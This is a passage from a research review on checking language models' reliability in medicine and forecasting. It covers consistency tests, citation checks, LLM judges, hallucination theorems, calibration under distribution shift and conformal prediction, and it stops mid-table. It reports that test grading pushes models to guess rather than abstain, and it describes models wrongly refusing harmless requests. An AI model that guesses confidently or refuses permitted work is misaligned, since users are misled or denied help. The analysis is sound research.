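Paleka and colleagues then tested whether forecasters that broke the rules less often also made better forecasts. They built forecasters from eight 2024 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, and prompted some to reason step by step. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o wrote the linked questions, and a language model rejected sets that lacked the intended logic. Most forecasters answered 500 sets for each rule, with each question asked in a separate query.

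The table shows how strongly the average violation correlated with the Brier score across forecasters. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Rule | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Consequence (includes deadlines) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
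| "Either A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

These correlations come from only 14 forecasters for the site questions and 12 for the news questions, and several of those are the same model with a different prompt. Part of the link is also due to stronger models doing better at most things. The forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. The conditional probability check predicted accuracy better than the exam did, but the negation check did not on news questions.

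Paleka and colleagues tested whether making GPT-4o mini's forecasts more consistent would also make them more accurate. Their program generated linked questions, collected the model's answers and replaced them with the opponent's best answers, which are always consistent with one another. The new forecaster broke the chosen rules less often, but it did not reliably improve on other rules or in its Brier scores. A forecaster that answered 50% to every question would be useless, yet it would perfectly satisfy the negation, rewording and expected evidence rules.

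Training a model to forecast can make it more consistent on some checks and less consistent on others. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to forecast. After training, the model's average violation on the same set of checks fell by 15% overall and by 75% for conjunction, but rose by 46% for negation.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 stock market cases. Each model received 60 days of returns for one stock and, in separate queries, gave probabilities for 14 linked events on the next trading day. Andrews and Sarkar treated these probabilities as fixed prices for bets and calculated the largest guaranteed profit from betting on the 14 events with a total stake of at most one dollar. This profit also measures how inconsistent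 the answers are. For example, giving 60% to both an event and its opposite scores 0.10, because each answer must move by 10 percentage points to make them consistent.

The scores ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.91. Some models were trained on data from after the test dates, which may have improved their Brier scores.

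GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers in all five repeats 95% of the time, so repeating the questions would not have revealed most of its contradictions. The contradictions almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one query. A hospital that wants forecasts for several related events may therefore get more consistent forecasts by asking for them together, although this result comes from one model and one kind of question.

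### Consistent errors and legitimate variation

A model can be perfectly consistent and wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that a model repeated in all 15 further samples. Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between sampled answers, separated errors that varied between samples from right answers well, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 for four small models. For repeated errors, the AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54, about the same as guessing. Larger models made fewer varying errors, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more.

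A second model may help catch repeated errors, because different models often repeat different ones. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases.

Inconsistent answers are sometimes justified. The estimated chance of a surge by the end of January should fall as the month passes without one. Two hospitals with different costs should get different advice from the same forecast. If two treatments are equally good, a model may reasonably name either.

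Andrews and Sarkar found that adding an irrelevant note to a question could raise inconsistency about tenfold. They accept that some notes, such as one expressing optimism about the stock, might justify a different forecast, but these notes would not justify forecasts that contradict one another.

### Checking a recommendation claim by claim

A recommendation usually contains several claims, and some may have support while others do not. Researchers therefore split the text and check each claim against the source that the model cited or received. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, did this with 14 models and 222 questions based on four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Each model received relevant sections of the guidelines and instructions to back every clinical claim with an exact quotation. The check had four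 steps:

1. Software split the answer into sentences, and a language model picked out those that made a checkable claim.
2. Software checked whether each claim had a citation.
3. Software compared each quotation with the source text.
4. A language model judged whether the quotations supported all of the claim, part of it or none of it, or contradicted it.

The table gives results for four of the models, as percentages of their claims. The last column also includes claims for which a further search found the missing evidence elsewhere in the sections the model had received.

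| Model | Exact quotation attached | Quotation fully supports claim | Supported after further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting at 12 weeks of pregnancy, to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation included the dose and the purpose but not the starting week. Most of the model's other shortfalls were also details missing from the quotation, and the search found evidence for most of them. So the 37% mainly shows how much a doctor would still have to check, and does not mean that the model invented the other 63%. At most one quotation per model contradicted a claim.

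These were favourable conditions, since Zhang and colleagues wrote questions whose answers were in the guidelines. The test also did not measure whether the claims were correct.

### Checking whether the reasons lead to the recommendation

A recommendation can fail to follow from the claims in an answer even when every claim is supported. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) addresses this by scoring stages of the reasoning separately, including finding the relevant results, doing the calculations, matching them to guidelines and recommending what to do next.

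*Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead traces the links between steps. A language model judges whether each step follows from earlier ones, and a search program then works backwards from each step towards the facts of the case. A step is supported if the search reaches those facts, unsupported if the chain breaks on the way, and an orphan if nothing earlier leads to it.

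The test used 40 real cases from children's urology, for which a small model, Qwen3-4B, had recommended the next step. In one case, the model correctly noted a mild varicocele (enlarged veins in the scrotum) and a narrowed urethral opening, then advised reassurance and no further imaging. The physician disagreed and wanted follow-up imaging and an assessment of the patient's urination. The program marked the observation about the varicocele as supported, but found no complete chain from the facts to the advice.

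Two physicians labelled all 305 reasoning steps in these cases, so the tracing method could be compared with language models that judged each step directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 90% of the steps that the physicians approved but caught only 41% of the ones they faulted. The best version of the tracing method caught 64% of the faulty steps but accepted only 53% of the good ones. Kohli and colleagues prefer tracing because their combined score penalises a large gap between the two rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the higher simple average, at 65% compared with 58%, but neither is accurate enough to replace a physician's review.

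A model's stated reasons can be sound without having influenced its answer. Bolla and colleagues tested this by removing each cited concept from the question and asking again. The answer changed for only 23% of the concepts. The model may still have used the others, because a diagnosis often has several independent signs in its favour and should still hold when one is removed.

### Automated judges and expert review

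Most of these tests use a language model as a judge, so their results depend on how often the judge is right. Researchers usually check this by comparing its verdicts with those of people. Simple percentages of agreement can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. If a doctor and a judge each mark 90% of claims as supported, they will agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

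*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

If they actually agree on 90% of the claims, kappa is 0.08/0.18 = 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Judges do best on narrow questions. On 70 cases from the guideline test, the judge that Zhang and colleagues used had kappas of 0.86 and 0.81 with two human annotators, close to the 0.85 between the annotators themselves. Both annotators, however, belonged to the research team. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a judge and trained annotators gave the same verdict on 95% of 3,864 specific items.

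LLM judges are less dependable on broader judgements. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, compared judges with physicians on five clinical tasks, and no standard model matched the physicians' agreement with one another on all five. On one set of difficult diagnostic cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same score as the physicians 68% of the time, about as often as the physicians agreed with one another. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 did so only 28% to 30% of the time with the same scoring guide. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) reports that when a judge and a clinician both called a chatbot's answer complete, their reasons had nothing in common about half the time.

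Physicians are an imperfect standard too. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), two physicians who scored the same items agreed with a kappa of only 0.51. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found that a group of language models agreed with an expert panel more closely than a second human panel did, although the second panel scored only 30 cases.

Random errors matter less for an overall rate than for a single claim, because some cancel out. A consistently lenient judge is a bigger problem. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), GPT-5.5 approved 17 of 50 responses that the stricter of two clinicians had rejected. Requiring four judges to agree before approving a response roughly halved that number, but the best single judge did about as well.

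Researchers can correct an overall rate if they know how often the judge errs in each direction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating these error rates on a sample that people have also labelled. Suppose a judge marks 80% of a hospital assistant's claims as supported. The sample shows that it accepts 95% of supported claims and correctly rejects 60% of unsupported ones. If the true share of supported claims is *t*, then

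0.80 = 0.95*t* + 0.40(1 − *t*)

and *t* is 73%. The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new claims as it did on the sample, which distribution shift can undermine. Kohli and colleagues found, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 46% of faulty steps in mathematics and 41% in urology, but DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 70% to 28%.

The labelled sample requires expert time, which is scarce. In *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care Settings*, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) reviewed 71 health studies that used human evaluators and found that most panels had five members or fewer. Buckley and colleagues reduced the need for new labels by training a smaller judge on physicians' scores. With 93 scored responses to two cases, the judge's agreement with physicians on the difficult diagnostic cases rose from 46% to 61%, still below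 the 67% agreement between physicians.

A small sample also leaves the corrected rate uncertain. If the hospital's experts found only 20 unsupported claims to test the judge on, the judge's true rate of rejecting such claims could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 81%. The share of the assistant's claims that are actually supported could then be anywhere from 55% to 80%, so the experts would need to label more claims before the hospital could say much about the assistant.

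## Mathematical accounts of why models make unsupported statements

Checking a statement against sources can show that it lacks support, but not why the model made it. Some false statements copy errors in the training text, and others were once true. Two mathematical arguments suggest that a model would still make false statements if every training document were correct and the world never changed. The computer scientists Adam Tauman Kalai and Santosh Vempala worked on both. The first concerns pretraining, and the second also tries to explain why later training has not solved the problem.

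### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Their example is a report that a woman ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Sums are not arbitrary, because a model can learn the rules of arithmetic. The argument rests on five simplifying assumptions:

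- The training documents are independent samples from a source of text that never changes.
- Each document contains at most one arbitrary fact, and all these facts are true.
- Plausible false statements vastly outnumber true ones.
- All statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true, as far as anyone could tell from those data.
- The model writes freely, without a question to answer.

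The model must also be calibrated as a predictor of text, which is different from having calibrated stated confidence. In this section, a model has text calibration if, at every level of probability, the statements it generates with about that probability make up the same share of its output as of real text. Pretraining encourages text calibration because it rewards accurate prediction of real documents.

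The argument then has three steps.

1. Some facts in real text will be missing from the training data. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how many. If a fifth of the training documents contain a fact that no other document mentions, then about a fifth of new documents will contain a fact that the model has never seen.
2. A model with text calibration must therefore devote about a fifth of its output to statements it has never seen. If it never wrote a new lunch report, it would be a poor predictor of text that is full of them.
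3. The model cannot tell which unseen statements are true, and nearly all of them are false. Nearly all of that fifth of its output is therefore false.

With 99% probability, the result is

rate of false statements ≥ *m* − *c* − 300*F*/*H* − 7/√*n*

Here *m* is the share of training documents whose fact appears only once, *c* is the error in text calibration, *F*/*H* is the ratio of true facts to possible false ones, and *n* is the number of documents. Suppose *n* is one million, *m* is 20%, and there are 100,000 possible falsehoods for every fact. A model with perfect text calibration (*c* = 0) must then make false statements at least 19% of the time (0.20 − 0.003 − 0.007 = 0.19). If *c* is 0.15, the minimum falls to 4%, so a model can avoid these errors by departing from text calibration.

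Kalai and Vempala also show that nobody could prove a much higher minimum rate of false statements. They describe a model that memorises its training facts and fills the remaining share *m* of its output with random unseen statements. This model has nearly perfect text calibration, and its rate of false statements is no higher than *m*.

The theorem does not explain errors about facts that appear many times in the training data. Models are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though real references usually appear many times. Kalai and Vempala suspect other causes, such as limited capacity to store so many details. The theorem also does not apply when a system can check its draft against a source text and discard whatever does not match. A hospital assistant that answers from an admission protocol can do this, so the theorem does not show that its errors are unavoidable.

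### From writing valid text to recognising it

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to other kinds of error, to models that answer questions, and to training text that includes "I don't know". Their main idea is that a language model can be used to classify text as valid or invalid, and a model that does this badly must also generate invalid text.

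The classification test contains equal numbers of valid texts, sampled from the training source, and errors, chosen at random from all *E* possible errors. If the model gives a text a probability above 1/*E*, the classifier accepts it as valid. Otherwise it rejects it. If the classifier is wrong about a share *w* of the test, then

error rate of generated text ≥ 2*w* − *V*/*E* − *d*

where *V* is the number of valid texts. The last term, *d*, compares how often the model and the training source produce texts that the classifier accepts. It measures text calibration at a single threshold. Pretraining should keep *d* small, because a model with a large *d* could improve its predictions simply by scaling the probabilities of all accepted texts up or down.

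The proof deals separately with the classifier's two kinds of mistake.

- **It accepts an error.** The model generates this error with a probability above 1/*E*, but the error makes up only 1/(2*E*) of the test. The model therefore generates such errors at least twice as often as they appear in the test.
- **It rejects a valid text.** Suppose such texts make up a share *b* of the training source, and so *b*/2 of the test. If *d* is small, texts that the classifier rejects also make up about *b* of the model's output. At most *V* of these texts are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/*E*, so valid texts account for no more than *V*/*E* of the output. The rest of *b* consists of errors.

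Suppose, for example, that a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. One date is valid and 364 are errors. Each date's probability, 1/365, is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. The only date it misclassifies is the true one, which makes up half of the test, so *w* is ½. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

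For arbitrary facts in general, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with 99% probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *d*

where *s* is the share of the *N* training examples that contain the only answer to their question, and *E* is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. They conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is the limit for very large datasets. If *d* is zero, the formula gives 18% for 100 million examples and only 8% for a million.

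Including "I don't know" in training text does not stop models from making unsupported statements. A model calibrated to that text declines to answer a question as often as the writers did, but whether the writers knew a person's birthday has no bearing on whether the model can state it correctly.

A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), reports that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted link between false statements, facts seen once and calibration.

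The link to classification also covers errors unrelated to rare facts, such as those that arise when a model is poorly suited to a task. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model, which works on tokens rather than single letters, answered two or three every time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

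Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift as another cause of errors. An unusual question, such as whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, may trigger a wrong answer. But their proofs assume that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. They expect more errors when the distributions differ, but their formulas cannot predict how many more.

### Why guessing pays in tests

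Developers use post-training partly to reduce false statements, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this effort. Most tests award 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a 60% chance of being right therefore earns 0.6 points on average, and even a guess with a 1% chance earns more on average than abstaining.

Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs 3 points. The expected score from answering at 60% confidence is then

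0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

so the model should abstain. At confidence *p*, the expected score is *p* − 3(1 − *p*), which is positive only above 75%. In general, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) makes answering worthwhile only when confidence is above *t*. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, as in the 2026 version.)

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how much harm it would do. Since test designers cannot know this for every user, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the marking rule in each question. They reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to mark replies to real users out of 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4, while a reply with factual errors could get 5 or 6.

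OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports results for two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost all the questions, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52%, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

The newer model's caution depends heavily on its instructions. In a later run on SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should guess if unsure. Its correct answers rose from 16% to 22% of the questions and its wrong answers rose from 21% to 77%, so only about one in ten of the additional answers was correct.

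They also tested whether a different marking rule would favour a simple method for reducing errors. Four models answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions. With the method, each model answered each question twice, compared the two answers and abstained if they disagreed. The table shows the average score per question under two marking rules.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated: one answer | Accuracy, no rule stated: two answers compared | Errors cost 1 point, rule stated: one answer | Errors cost 1 point, rule stated: two answers compared |
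|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The comparison lowered every model's accuracy but raised every model's score when errors were penalized. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore reject a method that reduces errors. Kalai and colleagues add that their method also helps when the prompt states that errors carry no penalty. But in that case the models picked the better of two answers and never abstained, so the gain of one or two percentage points was not due to caution.

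### What post-training does to calibration

If the two theorems are right, post-training can reduce false statements about rare facts only by weakening text calibration. As early evidence, Kalai and Vempala cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the version after reinforcement learning was less so. They acknowledge that this test measured confidence in the answer options, not text calibration. The theorems do not imply that multiple-choice calibration must get worse, because a model could decline to answer questions about obscure birthdays and still give accurate probabilities for the options in a multiple-choice question.

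Later research has linked the loss to particular training methods. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, cite evidence that reinforcement learning worsens calibration when it rewards only right answers, for the same reason that right-or-wrong tests encourage guessing. They also cite evidence that each stage of post-training makes a model's output less varied. They describe a study by Cao, Valiant and Liang of models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, in which errors built up during generation at about the same rate whatever the model's size.

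Post-training does not always make stated confidence unreliable, though. Claude Opus 4.6 was fairly well calibrated on ConfidenceBench, and training methods that reward honest confidence can reduce overconfidence. Developers rarely publish calibration results, so the trend across commercial models is hard to follow.

### How far the arguments reach

Neither theorem implies that false statements are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that looks up answers in a fixed database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise replies "I don't know". It makes no false statements, but it has poor text calibration because it never produces most of what people write.

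Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) claim in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that errors are inevitable. Their proof lists all models and all possible questions, then defines the true answers so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on. It counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Because the true answers are chosen to make each model wrong, the proof doesn't show how often a model would be wrong about, say, the dose of a real drug. A further theorem states that every model is wrong on infinitely many questions, but the printed proof is flawed because it uses each model only once when it needs to use each one infinitely often. A different numbering would fix the proof, but the theorem would still not give an error rate.

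Document search can supply facts that are missing from the training data, in which case the minimum error rates no longer apply. Kalai and colleagues reply that the grading argument still applies, because a right-or-wrong test rewards guessing whenever the search finds nothing conclusive. Models can also make errors when they have the right document. In the test on American heart guidelines described earlier, about 7% of GPT-5.4's claims were not fully supported by the sections it had received. Longer reasoning can fix mistakes such as miscounted letters, but it cannot supply missing facts such as an unpublished birthday.

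The theorems explain some contradictions. A model with text calibration that doesn't know a birthday must spread its guesses over many dates, so it will give different answers when asked again. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday. But the theorems do not explain why a model repeats the same wrong answer in every sample, as Tan and colleagues observed. Giving one wrong date every time would violate text calibration, so such errors must have another cause, such as a false training document or a model poorly suited to the task. The theorems also do not explain why a model assigns a 60% chance to a surge in patients and a 60% chance to no surge.

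These mathematical accounts also apply more directly to facts than to forecasts or advice. A dose or a publication date is either right or wrong, but a forecast that gives a surge a 30% chance is not false just because the surge happens. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not account for how serious an error is or for context missing from the question. Recommendations often depend on such context, for example whether a hospital has spare capacity nearby.

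New marking rules would probably help but may not be enough. A model can follow a 75% threshold only if it can identify which of its answers are less than 75% likely to be right. In the SimpleQA experiment, the prompt stated the marking rule, but all four models still scored below zero when wrong answers lost 3 or 9 points and the models did not compare two answers. They would have done better by always abstaining. OpenAI argues that it can be easier for a model to identify its limits than to answer correctly, since a model with no competence in Māori can decline a question in Māori. That example is less helpful for a model with some competence in Māori, which has to assess each answer.

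It is also unclear how strongly test scores influence developers. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though its accuracy on SimpleQA was slightly lower than o4-mini's. Kalai and colleagues used finished models in their experiment, so it does not show how much a model would improve if a developer trained it under the new rules. They also concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model might learn to abstain when a test specifies penalties but still guess when a hospital manager asks an ordinary question.

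### Four kinds of miscalibration

In November 2026, Hu and colleagues proposed a broader account in which false statements, repetitive output and wrongful refusals are all forms of miscalibration. They distinguish four types.

| Type | Example | What the output should match |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | GPT-4o may pick 7 more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10 | The distribution that the user requested |
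| Semantic | A model confidently states that "strawberry" contains two Rs | How often such claims are correct |
| Distributional | Stories about Black characters keep repeating the same few slang words | The range of valid answers |
| Metacognitive | A model refuses a harmless request because it contains the word "kill" | The model's actual ability, or the actual value of an action |

Hu and colleagues argue that all four types of problem share a root, which is a model's inability to represent its own uncertainty. They say lasting progress requires fixing that root, although they call their framework "diagnostic rather than causal". Critics could object that the problems are separate and need separate remedies, such as document search for false statements and better safety filters for wrongful refusals. Hu and colleagues reply that such remedies are patches, because a filter must itself be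 calibrated.

So far, the account relabels these failures more than it explains them. If they had a common cause, they should rise and fall together across models, or a remedy for one should improve the others. Hu and colleagues present no test of either prediction. Their best evidence for a common cause is that post-training seems to worsen both confidence and variety, which would connect two of the four types of failure.

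False statements and miscalibration can also occur separately. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong but assigns 0% confidence to every answer has no calibration error. The theorems also show that good text calibration can cause false statements. This is consistent with Hu and colleagues' claim that hallucination is miscalibration, because they mean the calibration of confidence in a claim. "Improving calibration" could therefore refer to two changes with opposite effects.

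A model can wrongly refuse a request even when it correctly estimates the probability of harm. For example, it might estimate a 2% chance of harm and refuse because its developer set the limit at 1%. A user who objects disagrees with the developer about how much risk is acceptable, not about the probability.

Someone must decide what range of answers is right before judging whether a model's output is too repetitive. Suppose 60% of specialists would operate on a patient and 40% would wait. A model that matched this split across runs would give different advice for identical patients and fail a consistency test. It could reflect the split and stay consistent by describing both options in every answer, along with the share of specialists who favour each.

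## Why confidence estimates fail to carry over to new conditions

Calibration depends on the cases as well as the model. If a hospital finds that an assistant's answers at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, the result holds for cases like those in the test. The assistant can be badly overconfident on other cases, even with the same weights. A short formula corrects the probabilities when only the base rate has changed, but correcting for most other shifts requires new cases with known outcomes.

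### Correcting for a changed base rate

Suppose a clinic tests a diagnostic tool on 1,000 patients, half of whom have the disease. The tool gives 100 patients an 80% chance of disease, and 80 of them have it, so this estimate is well calibrated. The tool gives this score to 16% of the patients with the disease (80 of 500) and 4% of those without it (20 of 500).

The clinic then uses the tool for screening, where 100 in 1,000 people have the disease. If the tool still gives each estimate to the same share of sick people and the same share of healthy people, it estimates an 80% chance of disease for 16 people who have it (16% of 100) and 36 who don't (4% of 900). Only 16 of these 52 people, or 31%, have the disease.

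Odds lead to the same result faster. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 80% corresponds to odds of 4. The odds for the base rate were 1 in the clinic's test and are 1/9 in screening. The correction is

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds) = 4 × 1/9 = 4/9

Odds of 4/9 correspond to a probability of 4/13, or 31%. A doctor who treats patients when the probability is above 50% would treat based on the tool's figure but not the corrected one.

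*Shift Happens* (2021) gives a version of the correction for any number of outcomes. It multiplies each probability by the ratio of the outcome's new frequency to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the correction by separating the base rate from the evidence in the patient's data. Under label shift, that evidence carries the same weight everywhere, so only the base rate needs replacing.

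The correction is wrong if the disease itself looks different in the new setting. For example, screening often finds disease at an earlier stage, when the signs may be weaker. The original probability must also be calibrated, and *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) states that modern neural networks do not produce calibrated probabilities. If only 60% of the clinic's patients with a score of 80% had the disease, the correct probability in screening would be 14%.

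The clinic may not know the new base rate either. Alexandari and colleagues tested an older method that estimates it from the tool's outputs. The method corrects every probability using a guess at the base rate, averages the results to get a better guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. It worked well after they calibrated the probabilities.

The formula is harder to apply to language models because it needs the old base rate, and a general model has not learned the task from cases with a known base rate. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) instead used the average of the model's own probabilities on a set of typical cases. They tested this on Jev, a commercial model from September 2026 that returns probabilities for a list of options instead of writing text. They resampled five public datasets to change only how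 common each answer was. The correction lowered Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech, but had no clear effect on the other three. Recalibrating with labelled cases reduced the error far more.

Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) on hate speech was already 0.279 before any shift. Across 2,000 simulated shifts, its error grew on average by at most one percentage point more than that of a classifier trained for the task, so the changed frequencies were not its main problem.

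### When the inputs or the right answers change

Covariate shift can spoil calibration even when the correct answer to each question stays the same. Suppose an assistant reads referral letters and always reports 80% confidence. It is right about 90% of typed letters and 50% of handwritten ones. In the hospital's test, three quarters of the letters were typed, so 80% of the answers were right and the assistant looked calibrated. If three quarters of the letters from the wards are handwritten, only 60% of its answers will be right.

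The hospital could have predicted this from its own test by counting each handwritten letter three times and each typed letter as one third. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives two conditions for this reweighting. The relation between input and answer must be the same in both settings, and the test must include every kind of case that occurs in use. If the test contained no handwritten letters, no reweighting could predict how the assistant would do on them. The hospital must also know which differences matter, and this is harder for free text than for two kinds of letter.

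Under concept shift, neither correction is possible. When a regulator lowers a limit, as with lead in factory workers' blood, advice that was right becomes wrong, but the workers' readings and the model's probabilities stay the same. Any formula that uses only those readings and probabilities gives the same result before and after the change, so it is wrong in at least one period. The hospital needs information about the new rule, such as the text of the regulation or a set of cases judged under it.

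### Conformal prediction and exchangeability

Conformal prediction does not need calibrated probabilities. It returns a set of answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, called the coverage. For multiple-choice questions and 90% coverage, a common version works as follows:

1. Give the model 99 questions with known answers and record the probability it assigns to each right answer.
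2. Subtract each probability from 1. A high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
3. Sort the scores and use the 90th smallest as the threshold. For *n* questions and an error rate of *α*, the position is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.
4. For a new question, return every option whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set includes every option to which the model gives at least 15%.

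The method assumes that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that all the orders in which they could have arrived are equally likely. The new question's score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so there is a 90% chance that it is among the lowest 90 and the set contains the right answer. This holds for any model, though a poor one produces larger sets. But the 90% is an average over all questions and is not guaranteed for each kind of question.

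The argument fails under distribution shift because the ranks are no longer equally likely. If the new questions are harder and the right answer's score exceeds 0.85 in 30% of them, coverage is 70%. Adding more of the old questions would not help.

Confidence estimates can fail to carry over even when the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the model and the questions fixed and changed only the temperature and the numerical precision. A higher temperature makes the model's probabilities more even. Operators often reduce numerical precision to save memory.

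Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to 81%, 14% and 5%. With the threshold above, the set contains all three options at a temperature of 1 but only the first at 0.5. If the right answer is the option that started at 25%, the set no longer contains it.

Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small open models, with about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, under 12 combinations of temperature and precision. The table shows average coverage, against a target of 0.90, at a temperature of 0.5 and 4-bit precision.

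| Dataset | Calibrated under the same settings | Calibrated under other settings, average | Calibrated under other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |

On a fourth dataset, of mobile phone actions, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target. Some mismatches on other datasets raised coverage instead of lowering it, so users cannot assume the error will always be in the same direction. Coverage errors were largest at low temperatures. Under mismatched settings on MMLU-Pro, average coverage was 0.639 at a temperature of 0.5, compared with 0.842 when the models ran at a range of temperatures.

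Calibrating separately under every combination of settings and using the most cautious threshold restored the target in nearly all cases, but produced larger sets. This requires a list of the settings that might be used, which a hospital renting a commercial model may not have. The hospital could instead test the model on the same labelled questions every month. A large and lasting change in the scores would suggest that the system had changed.

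### Thresholds tuned on one dataset and used on another

Many systems use a simpler rule, which accepts an answer if its uncertainty is below a threshold and otherwise flags it for checking. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such thresholds carry over to new conditions. The study used 19 uncertainty measures with Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and most of them with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

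For each measure, 500 questions were used to find the threshold that would flag a target share of wrong answers, such as 80%. That threshold was then applied to 1,000 trivia questions. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the target and the share of wrong answers actually flagged, over all targets from 0% to 100%.

| Measure | Llama, tuned on the same trivia set | Llama, tuned on school maths | GPT-4o-mini, tuned on the same trivia set | GPT-4o-mini, tuned on school maths |
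|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (disagreement in meaning between sampled answers) | 3.5 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
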